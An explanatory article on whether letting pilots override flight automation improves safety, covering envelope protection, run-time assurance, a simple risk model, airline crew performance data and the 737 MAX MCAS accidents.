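# Pilot Override and Onboard Autonomy in Safety-Critical Aircraft: Does Human Override Improve Safety?

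## Who can overrule whom in an aircraft, and when a second controller helps

In aviation, an override occurs when one controller, human or automatic, cancels or replaces the other's command. For example, a pilot overrides the autopilot by switching it off, and a fighter's computer overrides an unconscious pilot by pulling the aircraft out of a dive. Because people and computers share control of aircraft and crewed spacecraft, designers must decide who has final authority, meaning whose command the vehicle carries out when their commands conflict.

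The usual argument for letting the crew overrule the computer is that they can save the flight if it goes wrong. They can, but they can also overrule a computer that is working correctly, and that can lead to accidents too. Whether override makes flying safer depends on how often each happens, and the answer may differ between an airliner, a fighter and a lunar lander.

### From the pilot's hand to the control surfaces

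An aeroplane climbs, descends and turns because hinged surfaces on its wings and tail deflect the air. In older types, cables, pulleys and hydraulic valves connect those surfaces to the pilot's controls. According to *Flight Control Laws*, an article in the online aviation safety reference SKYbrary, nothing in such an aircraft prevents the pilot from flying too fast, banking too steeply or stalling. A stall is a loss of lift that happens when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, grows too large.

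An autopilot moves the control surfaces for the pilot, who selects a goal such as a heading of 270 degrees. A computer reads the present heading and bank angle from the sensors, works out which way to turn and how steeply, and sends commands to motors called servos, which move the surfaces. *Automated Flight Control*, a handbook chapter from the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes the pilot's job from then on as managerial, which means checking that the right mode is on, watching the result and being ready to fly by hand. Watching matters because an autopilot keeps following its setting even when the result is unsafe. In heading mode it will hold the selected heading until the fuel runs out, and if the pilot selects a climb steeper than the engines can sustain, some autopilots will fly the aircraft into a stall.

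Fly-by-wire goes further by sending the pilot's inputs to computers, which move the control surfaces even when the pilot is flying by hand. According to Airbus (2023), the technology became widespread in its airliners with the A320 in 1988, after earlier use on Concorde. In normal flight on an Airbus A330, the pilot pulls the sidestick to request a load factor, a multiple of the force of gravity, rather than to set the angle of a tail surface. The computers then find the surface movement that produces that load factor. With the stick at centre, they hold one g, which keeps the aircraft level.

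When every input passes through a computer, software can block some inputs. Envelope protection is flight-control software that resists or blocks commands that would lead to a stall, excessive speed or excessive bank.

A warning system has no hold on the controls at all. It turns sensor readings into lights, sounds and messages, and leaves the action to the crew. That can be less help than it seems. As SKYbrary's *Cockpit Automation* points out, an alarm after an automation failure gives the condition and leaves out the remedy, and a complicated failure can swamp the crew with messages, as when an Airbus A380 engine broke up after take-off from Singapore in 2010. (TCAS, the collision-warning system, does tell pilots to climb or descend, though they may refuse.)

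### Who has the last word

Pilots can overrule an ordinary autopilot. For airliners, the *Flight guidance system* section of the online US Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) requires a quick-disconnect control for each pilot, on the control wheel or its equivalent, and a warning that both pilots can see and hear when the autopilot disengages. The autopilot also must not create a hazard if the crew pushes against it without disconnecting it first. On the Boeing 777, such a push makes the flight computers disengage the autopilot and follow the pilot's inputs.

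That last requirement guards against a partial override, which can be worse than none. The FAA handbook warns pilots of light aircraft never to "help" an engaged autopilot. If a pilot presses on the control column while the autopilot is holding altitude, the autopilot trims the aircraft the other way, sometimes as far as the trim will go. In "more than a few events", the pilot lost all control and the aircraft crashed.

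The safety case for an airliner's autopilot also depends on a working crew. The federal rule forbids the autopilot to cause hazardous deviations even when it malfunctions, but this assumes that the pilot begins to correct the problem "within a reasonable period of time".

Manufacturers have disagreed about envelope protection. Airbus sets hard limits. With its full protections working, an A330 will not bank past 67 degrees or pitch its nose more than 30 degrees up or 15 degrees down, whatever the pilot does with the stick, and full back stick raises the wing only to a maximum angle of attack short of the stall. For the Airbus A321neo XLR, the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2024) legally require that a pilot's manoeuvres cannot produce a stall. Dassault's Falcon 6X business jet also has stall protection that, according to the FAA, "cannot be overridden by the flight crew".

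Boeing's fly-by-wire aircraft have soft limits. As the 777 nears the edge of its flight envelope, the controls get heavier and warnings sound, but a pilot who pulls hard enough can still exceed the limits.

Aviation Today (1999) reported the pilots' case for the soft limit. Ron Rogers, an A320 captain who worked on aircraft development for the Air Line Pilots Association, granted that a load above 3.8 g might damage the structure, but argued that "structural integrity is more severely compromised by terrain impact". On this view, a pilot about to hit a mountain should be free to pull more than the 2.5 g that the hard limit allows, even if doing so damages the aeroplane.

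Defenders of hard limits reply that a hard limit lets a frightened pilot pull the stick all the way back at once, without fear of stalling, and get close to the wing's best performance. Rogers's extra margin exists only above about 1.6 times the aircraft's stalling speed. The load a wing can produce grows with the square of airspeed, so below that speed the aircraft stalls before it reaches 2.5 g.

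Accident statistics do not settle whether pilots should be able to override envelope protection. Airbus reports an 89% fall in loss-of-control accidents for the latest generation of airliners with such protection, but this is the manufacturer's own figure, and newer aircraft differ from older ones in many ways besides their flight-control software. Airbus also counts the Boeing 777 and 787 among the protected types, so the figure supports having limits of some kind but is not evidence for or against letting pilots exceed them. The FAA acknowledged in 2023 that protections "can also restrict aircraft maneuverability", and its special conditions forbid them to interfere with the manoeuvres an emergency requires.

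Hard limits also depend on working equipment. Airbus software removes protections in steps as sensors and computers fail. All protections are available in what Airbus calls normal law. Faults in two of the A330's air-data units switch the aircraft to a version of alternate law that no longer limits bank or pitch, and in some cases no longer guards against a stall. If all three primary flight computers fail, the aircraft switches to direct law, in which the control surfaces follow the stick without any protections. Final authority can therefore pass from computer to pilot during a flight, just after equipment has failed. The FAA's conditions for the A321neo XLR account for this. The aircraft needs no stall warning while its stall protection works, but it must have one for any loss of protection that Airbus cannot show to be extremely improbable.

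In another arrangement, the pilot flies and the automation can take control away. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a general version of this design, called run-time assurance. A monitor simple enough to verify takes over from the primary controller when the vehicle is about to break a safety limit. The primary controller can be a person or software too complicated to verify. The monitor uses only the vehicle's state and the command, and works the same way for either.

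Timing is the hard part, because a monitor that waits until the vehicle reaches a limit will usually act too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not crashed yet but can no longer stop in time. For a vehicle at distance *s* from an obstacle with a maximum deceleration of one unit, the highest speed from which it can still stop is √(2*s*), so the monitor has to step in before the vehicle exceeds that speed. Auto GCAS, which takes control of a fighter about to hit the ground, follows this design, though the pilot can interrupt the recovery. Airbus airliners have a related but more limited function called alpha-floor, which automatically increases thrust when the angle of attack passes a set value.

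Finally, the human may not be in the aircraft. In *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, Hobbs and Li (2023) sort remote supervision by the person's place in the decision loop. With a human *in* the loop, the machine acts only after a person approves, which suits slow decisions such as planning a route. A human *on* the loop receives status updates and gives guidance while the machine acts independently. With the human *out of* the loop, the machine flies alone after some initial instructions, for instance because regular communication is impossible. A supervisor on the ground may formally hold final authority but can use it only if the radio link works and there is enough time to act.

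### Backups, and the faults they share

Engineers make aircraft safe largely by including more than one of each critical part. An earlier edition of the FAA's safety assessment guidance, since replaced by *System Design and Analysis* (2024), lists redundancy among the principles of fail-safe design, along with isolation, which means that the failure of one part should not cause another to fail. The A320 has seven flight-control computers and the A330 has five, and a single one of them can fly the aircraft in direct law.

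Identical copies of a controller protect against wear and chance failures, but much less against a mistake that every copy contains. A channel is a complete path from sensing through decision to movement of the controls. A common-cause failure is one fault, such as a false sensor reading or a design error, that disables several channels at once or makes them act wrongly. The standard remedy is diverse redundancy, in which the backup works differently from the primary so that one fault is unlikely to defeat both. According to Sommerville's (2004) teaching slides on the Airbus system, the primary and secondary flight computers use different processors, come from different companies and contain chips from different manufacturers.

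Each of those computers also has a command unit and a monitor unit, with a comparator to check one against the other. The design serves two demands that *Airbus Fly-by-Wire* (Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris) treats as central: the system must not put out erroneous signals, and it must be available. These demands conflict, since a computer that shuts itself down at the first sign of disagreement avoids sending erroneous signals but is no longer available. The comparator can also miss errors caused by false input, because both units receive the same input and can agree on the wrong answer.

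Hobbs and Li observe that most aircraft use triple or quadruple redundant systems with voting. They add that redundancy may not be the best solution for artificial intelligence, because AI can be brittle and fail in unconventional ways.

In theory, a crew is the most diverse backup available. Pilots reason differently from flight software, so their judgement is a separate channel. They can recognise a situation that no programmer foresaw, look out of the window, and notice that the engines sound wrong.

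A pilot overriding the automation often relies on the same sensors and actuators that the automation uses. On the A330, the units that measure airspeed, altitude and attitude feed the flight computers, which pass data on to the system that drives the pilots' displays, so a bad reading can reach both the crew and the software. The pilot's commands then travel back through the flight computers to the same actuators that the autopilot uses. Some designs include ways to bypass the computers. The 777 has a switch that cuts out its primary flight computers and sends the pilot's inputs to the actuators through simpler electronics, and if all electrical power fails, cables still reach the stabiliser and some of the spoilers. These backups help a crew that already knows the computers are at fault, but not one that has been misled by its displays.

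### A test for override

How much good does the second controller do? Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, set out a way to choose between a person and a machine for detecting failures. It weighs each one's misses and false alarms by their costs and by how likely a failure is in the first place. A pared-down version, in which the only cost is an accident, fits the question of override and needs four numbers, all of them per flight:

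- *a*, the chance that the automation is dangerously wrong;
- *d*, the chance that the crew, when it is wrong, overrides it and recovers;
- *f*, the chance of a false override, in which the crew overrules automation that was right;
- *h*, the chance that a false override causes an accident.

Without override, every dangerous error of the automation ends in an accident, so the risk is *a*. With override, accidents come from two sources. One is a missed override, where the crew fails to correct the automation or does so too late, with probability *a*(1 − *d*). The other is a harmful false override, with probability (1 − *a*)*fh*. The total is

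*a*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *a*)*fh*

and this is smaller than *a* exactly when

*ad* > (1 − *a*)*fh*.

The left side is the accidents the crew prevents and the right side the accidents it causes.

Suppose, hypothetically, that the crew rescues 80% of the flights on which the automation fails (*d* = 0.8) and wrongly overrules it on one flight in a thousand (*f* = 0.001), and that one in a thousand of those errors causes an accident (*h* = 0.001). False overrides then cause about one accident per million flights, however good the automation is. If the automation is dangerously wrong on one flight in 100,000, override cuts the risk from 10 accidents per million flights to about 3. If it is wrong on one flight in 10 million, the same crew raises the risk tenfold, from 0.1 per million to about 1. The break-even point is near *a* = 0.00000125, or one dangerous automation failure in 800,000 flights.

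Illustrative accidents per million flights, with *f* = *h* = 0.001:

| Automation dangerously wrong on | No override | Override, *d* = 0.8 | Override, *d* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 flight in 100,000 | 10 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| 1 flight in 800,000 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 1 flight in 10 million | 0.1 | 1.02 | 1.06 |

A designer can improve the balance without changing the automation by making false overrides rarer or harmless. A pilot who wrongly disconnects the autopilot in calm cruise probably does no damage, so *h* is tiny in that case. The same inequality applies when a machine overrules a person, which Hobbs and colleagues illustrate with lift doors. A door that fails to sense a passenger can injure someone, but reopening unnecessarily wastes only a few seconds, so the designer should accept many false alarms.

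The chance that the automation fails, *a*, is hard to estimate. Civil aviation requires a catastrophic failure to be "extremely improbable", which Hobbs and colleagues give as one in a billion per flight hour. That standard applies to failures that somebody thought to analyse, and people want a pilot on board mostly for the errors that nobody did. If the analysed failures were the only ones, override would do more harm than good on the figures above, but uncertainty about the rest favours letting the crew override. Suppose a designer is 90% confident that the automation fails on one flight in 10 million, but sees a 10% chance that an overlooked flaw raises this to one in 50,000. The average is about 2.1 per million flights, which is above the break-even point, so override is worth having even though the designer's best guess would count against it.

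### What the model leaves out

The inequality treats *d* as a fixed property of the crew, but *d* may be close to zero for faults in which one bad sensor misleads both the computer and the pilots. If half of all dangerous faults are of this sort, *d* falls from 0.8 to 0.4, as in the last column of the table, and the automation has to be twice as unreliable before override improves safety. Shared or faulty instruments can also raise *f*, because a display that fails while the computer still has good data can lead the crew to correct a nonexistent error.

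The time available to take over matters at least as much. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic case for this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper on industrial plants that drew some of its examples from the cockpit. She noted that operators of manually controlled plants would arrive a quarter to half an hour before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over at once lacks that feel and acts on minimal information. Automation can also hide a developing fault by correcting for it until the trend is beyond control. Bainbridge saw no role for the operator in failures that unfold within a few seconds. She argued that the response has to be automatic, and that nobody should build the plant if nobody can build a reliable response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

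The simple model leaves out the downside of switching control. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) adds a penalty for each transfer and a probability that a human who wants to take over actually does. In a simulation of a quadrotor drone descending to a set altitude, a policy that weighed these factors before switching scored a total penalty of 40.5 (lower is better), about 6% below leaving the human in control throughout and 11% below leaving the automation in control. (The paper's conclusion reports much larger gains, which do not match its table of results.) A more obvious rule, which calls in the human whenever the error grows too large, scored 55.3, worse than either controller alone. The "human" was another control program with a made-up attention profile, so the percentages can't be applied to pilots. The result does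 show that a sensible-looking handover rule can lose the benefit of having two controllers.

Skill also links *d* to *a*. Bainbridge argued that manual skill decays without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent years monitoring may have only a novice's skill when taking over, usually when something unusual has gone wrong. Bainbridge also cited laboratory work on vigilance in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happened on the display. SKYbrary similarly reports that airline pilots who always fly with automatic thrust lose the habit of checking their speed and may not react to a large deviation when the system drops out.

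Under the inequality, this loss of skill means that better automation gradually weakens the case for a human backup. Suppose engineers cut dangerous failures from 10 per million flights to 2, and the crew's *d* falls from 0.8 to 0.4 because it has less to do. Total risk still drops, from 3 per million flights to 2.2, but the automation alone would now have a risk of 2. The crew, which used to prevent most accidents, now causes slightly more than it prevents. If *d* had stayed at 0.8, total risk would have been 1.4. Bainbridge, writing about operators of all kinds, concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

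## Ordinary airline flights: how often crews correct failures and how often they cause them

On a routine airline flight, the autopilot does most of the steering, and the two pilots can normally disconnect it at any moment. The pilots also have information that the autopilot lacks, such as advice by radio from the airline's engineers and, occasionally, a passenger's report of fuel streaming from a wing.

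To judge whether letting pilots override automation makes flying safer, we need to know how often crews rescue flights and how often they endanger them. The dangerous cases are much easier to count, because investigators examine the pilots' actions in detail after an airliner crashes, but often nobody investigates when a crew handles a failure and lands safely.

*Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013) covers both flights that went wrong and routine ones. The FAA and the industry ran the working group jointly, with members from Airbus, Boeing, airlines, the pilots' union and universities. The group read 26 accident reports and 20 reports on major incidents, meaning events short of an accident that a formal board investigated. It also used 734 reports that pilots and controllers had sent to NASA's voluntary Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), and interviews with eleven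 airlines, six manufacturers and a training organisation. For routine flights, it used results from the Line Operations Safety Audit, in which trained observers had watched crews at work on 9,155 flights worldwide.

None of these sources is a random sample of flights. The Working Group chose accidents and incidents that involved control of the flight path, happened after a 1996 FAA study of the same subject, and had a final report by July 2009. It warned that its percentages for them do not represent accidents and incidents in general. Pilots choose what to report to ASRS and write their reports from memory. The audits come closest to everyday flying, though pilots may be more careful than usual with an observer in the cockpit.

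### What crews deal with on normal flights

Only one flight in ten followed the plan the crew first entered in the flight management system, the computer that holds the route. On the others something changed, such as the weather, a controller's instructions or the state of the aircraft. Usually the computer was flying the plan correctly, but the plan had gone out of date. A computer that could only fly the plan it had at the gate could rarely complete the flight, and at present pilots revise the plan.

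Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019), in *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, report a similar result from the tracks of more than 10 million flights into 32 US airports. Only 12.4% fully followed the published arrival route and altitudes. The tracks don't show why the rest deviated, though some crews may have been avoiding a thunderstorm.

Equipment failures are less common, but the observers still recorded an aircraft malfunction as a threat on 20% of normal flights. The Working Group defines a threat as anything that can complicate a flight and potentially reduce its safety margin, so a malfunction can count without putting anyone in danger. A 2017 update added accidents and incidents from 2006 to 2016 and newer audit data, and later researchers cite both versions for the 20% figure.

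Malfunctions were also a threat in over half of the major incidents, but a factor in only 15% of the accidents, or four of the 26. Crews may be good at handling broken equipment and crash for other reasons, but this comparison is weak evidence for that. A serious malfunction counts as an incident rather than an accident if the plane lands safely, so the classification produces part of the difference.

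### Failures without a checklist

Crews normally handle a malfunction with a checklist, but the Working Group found cases in which no checklist existed or several failures called for several checklists at once. In January 2008, for example, both engines of a British Airways Boeing 777 lost power on final approach to Heathrow, an unprecedented failure. The crew kept the aircraft flying with its wings level until it hit the ground. Interviewees worried that such failures were becoming more common, because manufacturers cannot test every combination of faults in tightly connected electronics.

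*Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures* (Chandra, Sparko and Kendra, 2023), a study for the FAA by the US Department of Transportation's Volpe Center, describes two more cases. In January 2009, birds knocked out both engines of US Airways Flight 1549 at about 2,800 feet. The crew started the checklist for a double engine failure but could not finish it, because it was designed for a failure at much higher altitude. The captain landed the Airbus A320 in the Hudson River less than four minutes after take-off, and everyone survived.

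The crew of Qantas Flight 32 had far more time when an engine on their A380 broke up after leaving Singapore in 2010. They spent 50 minutes working through the aircraft's failure messages and came to doubt some of the instructions. They landed an hour and 50 minutes after the failure, and nobody was hurt.

People rightly cite these cases as reasons to keep pilots, but the crew does not deserve all the credit. On Flight 1549, the captain chose to land on the river, which no software on board could have done. The Working Group noted that the A320's stall protection also helped on the way down.

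Most failures are less dramatic. Chandra and colleagues searched ASRS for recent equipment problems on airline and charter flights and found 456 records. They discarded 128 with very short narratives and read the rest in random order until they had 20 in which the fault affected, or could have affected, control of the aircraft. In about half of the 20, the crew had trouble working out what was wrong. In nearly all of them, the crew never fixed the fault in flight, and most diverted or turned back, so "correcting a failure" usually means landing safely with the fault still there. Checklists worked in most cases and fell short in a few.

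On one Boeing 737 in the sample, the steering bars on the captain's display kept disappearing and reappearing. The automatic throttle advanced one engine's throttle and then disconnected. A light warned of low fuel pressure with 22,000 pounds of fuel on board, and another indicated a trim problem although the aircraft's pitch had not changed. The crew found nothing in the handbook that matched, and the airline's maintenance staff, reached by radio, had no clear solution either. The captain returned to the departure airport and landed overweight rather than spend two and a half hours burning off fuel. A human crew was useful here because it could notice that the warnings did not match the aircraft's behaviour, and stop looking for the cause.

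Another crew in the sample caused a problem and then recovered from it. Before take-off, the pilots disagreed about whether the rules allowed them to depart with a fault in a flight-control computer. They chose the wrong interpretation and left in an aircraft that was not safe to fly. On final approach, the first officer's switch failed to disconnect the autopilot. The captain, whose switch still worked, took over and landed.

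Twenty reports can't establish a success rate, and all 20 come from pilots who survived. Earlier work reviewed by Chandra and colleagues is less favorable to crews. Burian and Barshi (2003) judged that crews had handled the situation well in 25 of 107 ASRS reports on emergencies and abnormal events. Crews did well in emergencies they had trained for, but they often faced situations they hadn't trained for.

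Pilots can also be slow to respond to failures. FAA guidance for testing autopilots allows pilots three seconds between recognizing a malfunction in climb, cruise or descent and acting to correct it. Beringer and Harris (1997) gave 25 private pilots a simulated runaway of the pitch trim, the setting that holds the nose up or down. The pilots took 10.5 seconds on average to first respond, and 35 seconds to pull the circuit breaker that stopped the runaway. The comparison is a little unfair because airline pilots have more training and the measured times start at the failure rather than at its recognition, but the aircraft keeps moving while the pilot works out that something is wrong.

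### What crews get wrong

Investigators found a manual-handling error in over 60% of the accidents that the Working Group reviewed. This broad category includes poor recovery from a stall or steep bank, failure to watch the speed, wrong flap and power settings, and failure to take the controls after the autopilot had disconnected, sometimes because nobody noticed that it had.

Crews made errors in selecting an autopilot mode in seven of the 26 accidents (27%). In 2004, the crew of Pinnacle Airlines Flight 3701 wrongly chose a mode that holds a set rate of climb whether or not the engines can sustain it. The autopilot followed that setting, and the aircraft reached 41,000 feet at a dangerously low speed and later crashed.

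In roughly a quarter of the accidents, pilots trusted the automation too much, and some were reluctant to intervene. These look like missed overrides. In over half, the pilots had become so disengaged from the flight that they were unprepared to take control. The categories overlap, so one accident can appear in all of them. None of them counts false overrides separately, so the figures don't measure one of the main risks of giving pilots final authority.

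The audits do show that a sensible intervention can introduce errors. An approach is unstabilised when the aircraft is too fast, too high or otherwise outside its limits close to the runway. The textbook response is to go around, which means climbing away to try again. Crews went around from only 3% of unstabilised approaches, and 98% of those go-arounds exceeded some limit, such as the maximum speed for the flaps. By comparison, 87% of unstabilised approaches ended in a landing within all limits. These figures don't make landing the safer choice, because exceeding a flap speed is far less serious than running off a runway. But go-arounds are rare, and crews are evidently not very good at them.

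Chandra and colleagues cite two older studies that point in different directions on whether crews are getting better or worse at handling failures. A 1998 industry study found that engines had become much more reliable over 20 years, while accidents in which a crew mishandled an engine malfunction were as frequent per departure as before. If so, crews were mishandling a larger share of fewer failures, as one would expect if skill fades with disuse. Roelen and Wever (2005), looking at 476 accidents from the 1990s, found inappropriate responses in 25% of cases on older aircraft and 4% on the latest types. However, they marked a crew as wrong for following the airline's manual where it differed from the manufacturer's, so these percentages may partly reflect how they defined an error.

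### Does pilot error cause most accidents?

Human error is implicated in up to 80% of accidents, according to Holbrook and colleagues. People often turn this into the stronger claim that pilots cause 80% of accidents, but human error includes mistakes by controllers and mechanics, and an error can contribute to an accident without being its main cause. Even so, investigators name the flight crew as a causal factor in over 60% of fatal accidents to large transport aircraft, according to Etherington, Kramer and colleagues (2017) in *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety During an In-Flight Airspeed Failure*.

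Some people conclude that aircraft would be safer without pilots. According to Holbrook and colleagues, Uber did so in its plans for air taxis, calling pilot error a leading cause of deaths and proposing to reach full autonomy as quickly as possible.

That conclusion doesn't follow. In some "pilot error" accidents, the automation or equipment went wrong first and the crew failed to save a flight that would also have crashed without them. The statistic also omits every flight that pilots saved from crashing. Holbrook and colleagues compare this to a problem from the Second World War. The military wanted to put armour where returning bombers had the most bullet holes, until the statistician Abraham Wald pointed out that aircraft hit elsewhere had not come back. Accident investigators have the opposite problem, since they mostly study the aircraft that were lost.

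*Solving the brittleness problem* (Mohrmann, 2026) cites an industry figure of 1.13 accidents per million flights for 2019. If pilots caused 80% of these accidents and removing pilots prevented all of those, there would be about 0.9 fewer accidents per million flights. Both assumptions are generous to the case for removing pilots.

If 20% of flights have a malfunction, that is 200,000 per million flights. If only a crew could have prevented an accident on one in 10,000 of those, removing the pilots would cause 20 accidents per million flights and prevent 0.9. At a share of one in a million, removing them would cause only 0.2, and flying would be safer without them. The break-even share is about one in 220,000. Nobody has measured the real share, and we cannot work it out by counting pilot errors.

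### Does every malfunction handled count as a rescue?

The opposite mistake is to treat all those malfunctions as accidents that pilots averted. *A New Approach To Resilient Performance In Aviation Safety*, a recent opinion piece in Aviation Week, reports that pilots intervene to manage malfunctions on a fifth of flights. It quotes NASA cognitive scientist Jon Holbrook as saying that pilot intervention has "kept millions of flights safe". That figure of a fifth appears to be the Working Group's old one, which originally measured the share of flights on which observers noted a malfunction as a threat.

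Not all of those flights would have crashed without the crew's intervention. If they had, an airliner without pilots would crash on one flight in five, which is absurdly high. Aircraft have backups for nearly everything, and most single failures leave plenty of working equipment. Two of the 20 faults in the Volpe sample went away by themselves in a later phase of flight. Many of the diversions were precautions, and nobody knows how many of the aircraft would have reached their destinations anyway.

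Counting malfunctions can also overstate how much pilots did, because automation may have done some of the work. *Top-Level Automation* (Rosenkrans, 2012) reports a talk by Mike Carriker, then a chief pilot at Boeing. He said that if both engines of a Boeing 787 fail, a small emergency turbine powers the autopilot, which stays on during automatic attempts to restart the engines. An observer in the cockpit can't see what the aircraft would have done without the crew, so observation alone can't establish that the crew rescued the flight.

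### Measuring what pilots do right

NASA researchers conceded that the evidence of crews routinely coping with failures was "anecdotal", the Flight Safety Foundation reported, and set out to measure the pilots' contribution. Etherington and colleagues gave crews in a Boeing 737-800 simulator an airspeed failure and varied the size of the crew. A simulator experiment can hold the failure constant, which is impossible with accident reports. But removing one of two pilots measures only what the second pilot adds, so the results provide little evidence about an aircraft with no pilots.

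To find successes in everyday flying, Holbrook and colleagues interviewed pilots and tower controllers, who could readily describe how they prevented problems but saw no reason to report it because they considered it part of the job. The researchers also searched recorded flight data for cases in which a pilot acted before the aircraft exceeded a limit. One pilot avoided passing 1,000 feet too fast by resetting the selected speed, and another did so by slowing the descent. These corrections are small, and most aircraft that pass 1,000 feet too fast don't crash. But if pilots do prevent many accidents, they probably do so largely through corrections like these, which would rarely appear in accident reports.

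The weakness of this method is that a researcher looking for good behaviour will find it, just as an accident investigator looking for errors will find errors. Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj (2023), in *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation*, studied 14 accidents in which the crew had prevented a worse outcome. They credit the crews' communication, calmness and persistence, and their readiness to depart from a checklist that did not fit. Because they chose the accidents for their outcomes, the study can show how crews save aircraft but not how often. More usefully, they also compared similar emergencies that ended differently, including five in which both engines failed.

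Sarter and colleagues expect aircraft to still need pilots to handle hidden software faults, unanticipated failures, and floods of alarms from tightly connected systems. But Mohrmann finds modern crews weakest in similar situations. Drawing on accidents from the past two decades and on earlier research, Mohrmann describes crews' response to confusing failures as "brittle". Pilots trained mainly to follow procedures perform very well when a procedure fits the situation but can fail badly when none does.

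Both could be right, because a crew may be the only part of the aircraft able to make sense of a failure that no engineer foresaw, and still fail to do so most of the time. The average success rate of crews across all malfunctions would then be a poor guide to how crews handle the few that matter most, because nearly all the malfunctions counted would be routine faults with a good checklist.

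## Flight computers that acted on false data: the 737 MAX, Qantas 72 and the 2025 A320 fault

Some of the most confusing failures begin when a flight computer works as designed but on false data. One bad sensor can make the computer move the controls and corrupt the crew's instruments at the same time. This is a common-cause failure, and it makes the crew a less reliable backup just when they are needed. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed this way within five months, killing 346 people, even though the pilots of both could overrule the computer.

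### How MCAS moved the nose

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB's) *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing found during development that the new engines and their casings tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack. Boeing's remedy included the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that lowers the nose in those conditions.

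Two surfaces on the tail control pitch. The pilot pulls or pushes the control column to move the elevator, a hinged flap at the back of the tailplane. Trimming tilts the tailplane itself, called the stabiliser, so that the aircraft holds its pitch without a constant pull on the column. MCAS moved the stabiliser, which is much larger than the elevator, so a pilot pulling hard on the column may be unable to keep the nose up if the stabiliser tilts far enough.

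As Boeing first delivered it, the system worked like this:

1. A flight computer read the angle of attack from one of the aircraft's two sensors.
2. If the flaps were up, the autopilot was off and the reading was above a threshold, MCAS trimmed the nose down for up to about ten seconds.
3. Once the reading fell below the threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser back.
4. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement at any time with the electric trim switches on their control wheels.
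5. If the reading was still high five seconds after the pilot stopped trimming, MCAS trimmed the nose down again.

This sequence ends by itself when the sensor works, because lowering the nose lowers the angle of attack. If the sensor is stuck on a high reading, step 3 never happens, and each correction gains the pilot only five seconds.

Pulling on the column did not stop MCAS either. On older 737s, pulling against the trim cuts off the trim motor, but Boeing disabled that feature for MCAS, which had to work while a pilot was pulling the aircraft towards a stall. To override MCAS completely, the crew had to use a pair of cutout switches between the pilots. These disconnected the trim motor from both the automation and the pilots' own electric trim, so the crew then had to trim by turning a wheel by hand.

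### Three crews with the same fault

Three crews are known to have faced this fault, and one of them landed safely. On 28 October 2018, mechanics in Denpasar, Indonesia, fitted a Lion Air MAX with a left sensor that read about 21 degrees too high, and their installation test did not detect the error. On that evening's flight to Jakarta, the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall, started as the nose lifted for take-off and continued for the rest of the flight. The captain's airspeed and altitude readings also differed from the first officer's.

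When the flaps came up, MCAS began trimming the nose down. The pilots countered it several times with electric trim before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain then used the cutout switches to turn off the trim motor. When he put them back to normal as a test, the problem returned almost at once, so he cut the motor out again. The pilots trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. A third qualified pilot was also in the cockpit to help.

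After landing, the crew reported the disagreeing instruments but not the stick shaker or their use of the cutout switches, so the airline did not learn how they had saved the flight.

The next morning, the same aircraft took off as Lion Air Flight 610 with the same false reading. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times with electric trim, mostly bringing the stabiliser back to between 5 and 6 units (lower numbers mean more nose-down). Meanwhile, the first officer looked for the unreliable airspeed checklist and then read it aloud. That checklist matched one of the symptoms, but the remedy was in the runaway stabiliser checklist.

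About eight minutes after MCAS first activated, the captain asked the first officer to fly. The first officer trimmed in shorter bursts, which did not fully offset MCAS's inputs. Within a minute the stabiliser went from 5.4 units to 0.3, and the first officer was pulling on the column with 93 pounds of force when the aircraft dived into the Java Sea. All 189 people on board died.

On 10 March 2019, the left sensor of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 failed just after take-off. Its reading jumped to 74.5 degrees while the right sensor's stayed near 15. According to the Ethiopian Accident Investigation Bureau's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report B737* (2022), the first MCAS activation lasted nine seconds and left the stabiliser at 2.1 units, compared with 5.6 at take-off. The captain trimmed up for only about two seconds. MCAS then activated again, and the captain trimmed for nine seconds,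 which undid the second activation but not the first.

The first officer then suggested the cutout switches, and the crew used them about 38 seconds after the trouble began. This was the right override, and when MCAS activated a third time, the stabiliser did not move. However, the stabiliser was still at 2.3 units, and both pilots had to pull hard to keep climbing. The engines were still near take-off power, and the aircraft soon passed its maximum operating speed of 340 knots. The first officer tried to trim by hand, without success.

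Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis* explains why. Pulling back on the column puts an air load on the elevator, which is attached to the stabiliser, and this makes the stabiliser harder to move. Air loads also grow roughly with the square of speed, so at 340 knots they are nearly twice what they would be at 250. The pilots had to pull to keep the nose up, but pulling helped to jam the wheel that would have reduced the force they had to hold.

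The crew apparently switched the motor back on two and a half minutes after switching it off. They made two brief nose-up inputs. Five seconds later MCAS activated for the fourth time, and the aircraft dived and crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

| | Lion Air, 28 October 2018 | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left sensor read too high by | about 20° | about 20° | up to 59° |
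| Response with electric trim | Countered MCAS several times | Countered MCAS over 20 times, until the last minute | Partly countered MCAS |
| Cutout switches | Used and left off after one test | Never used | Used after 38 seconds, then reversed |
| First MCAS activation to crash | Landed safely | 9 minutes 20 seconds | 3 minutes 45 seconds |

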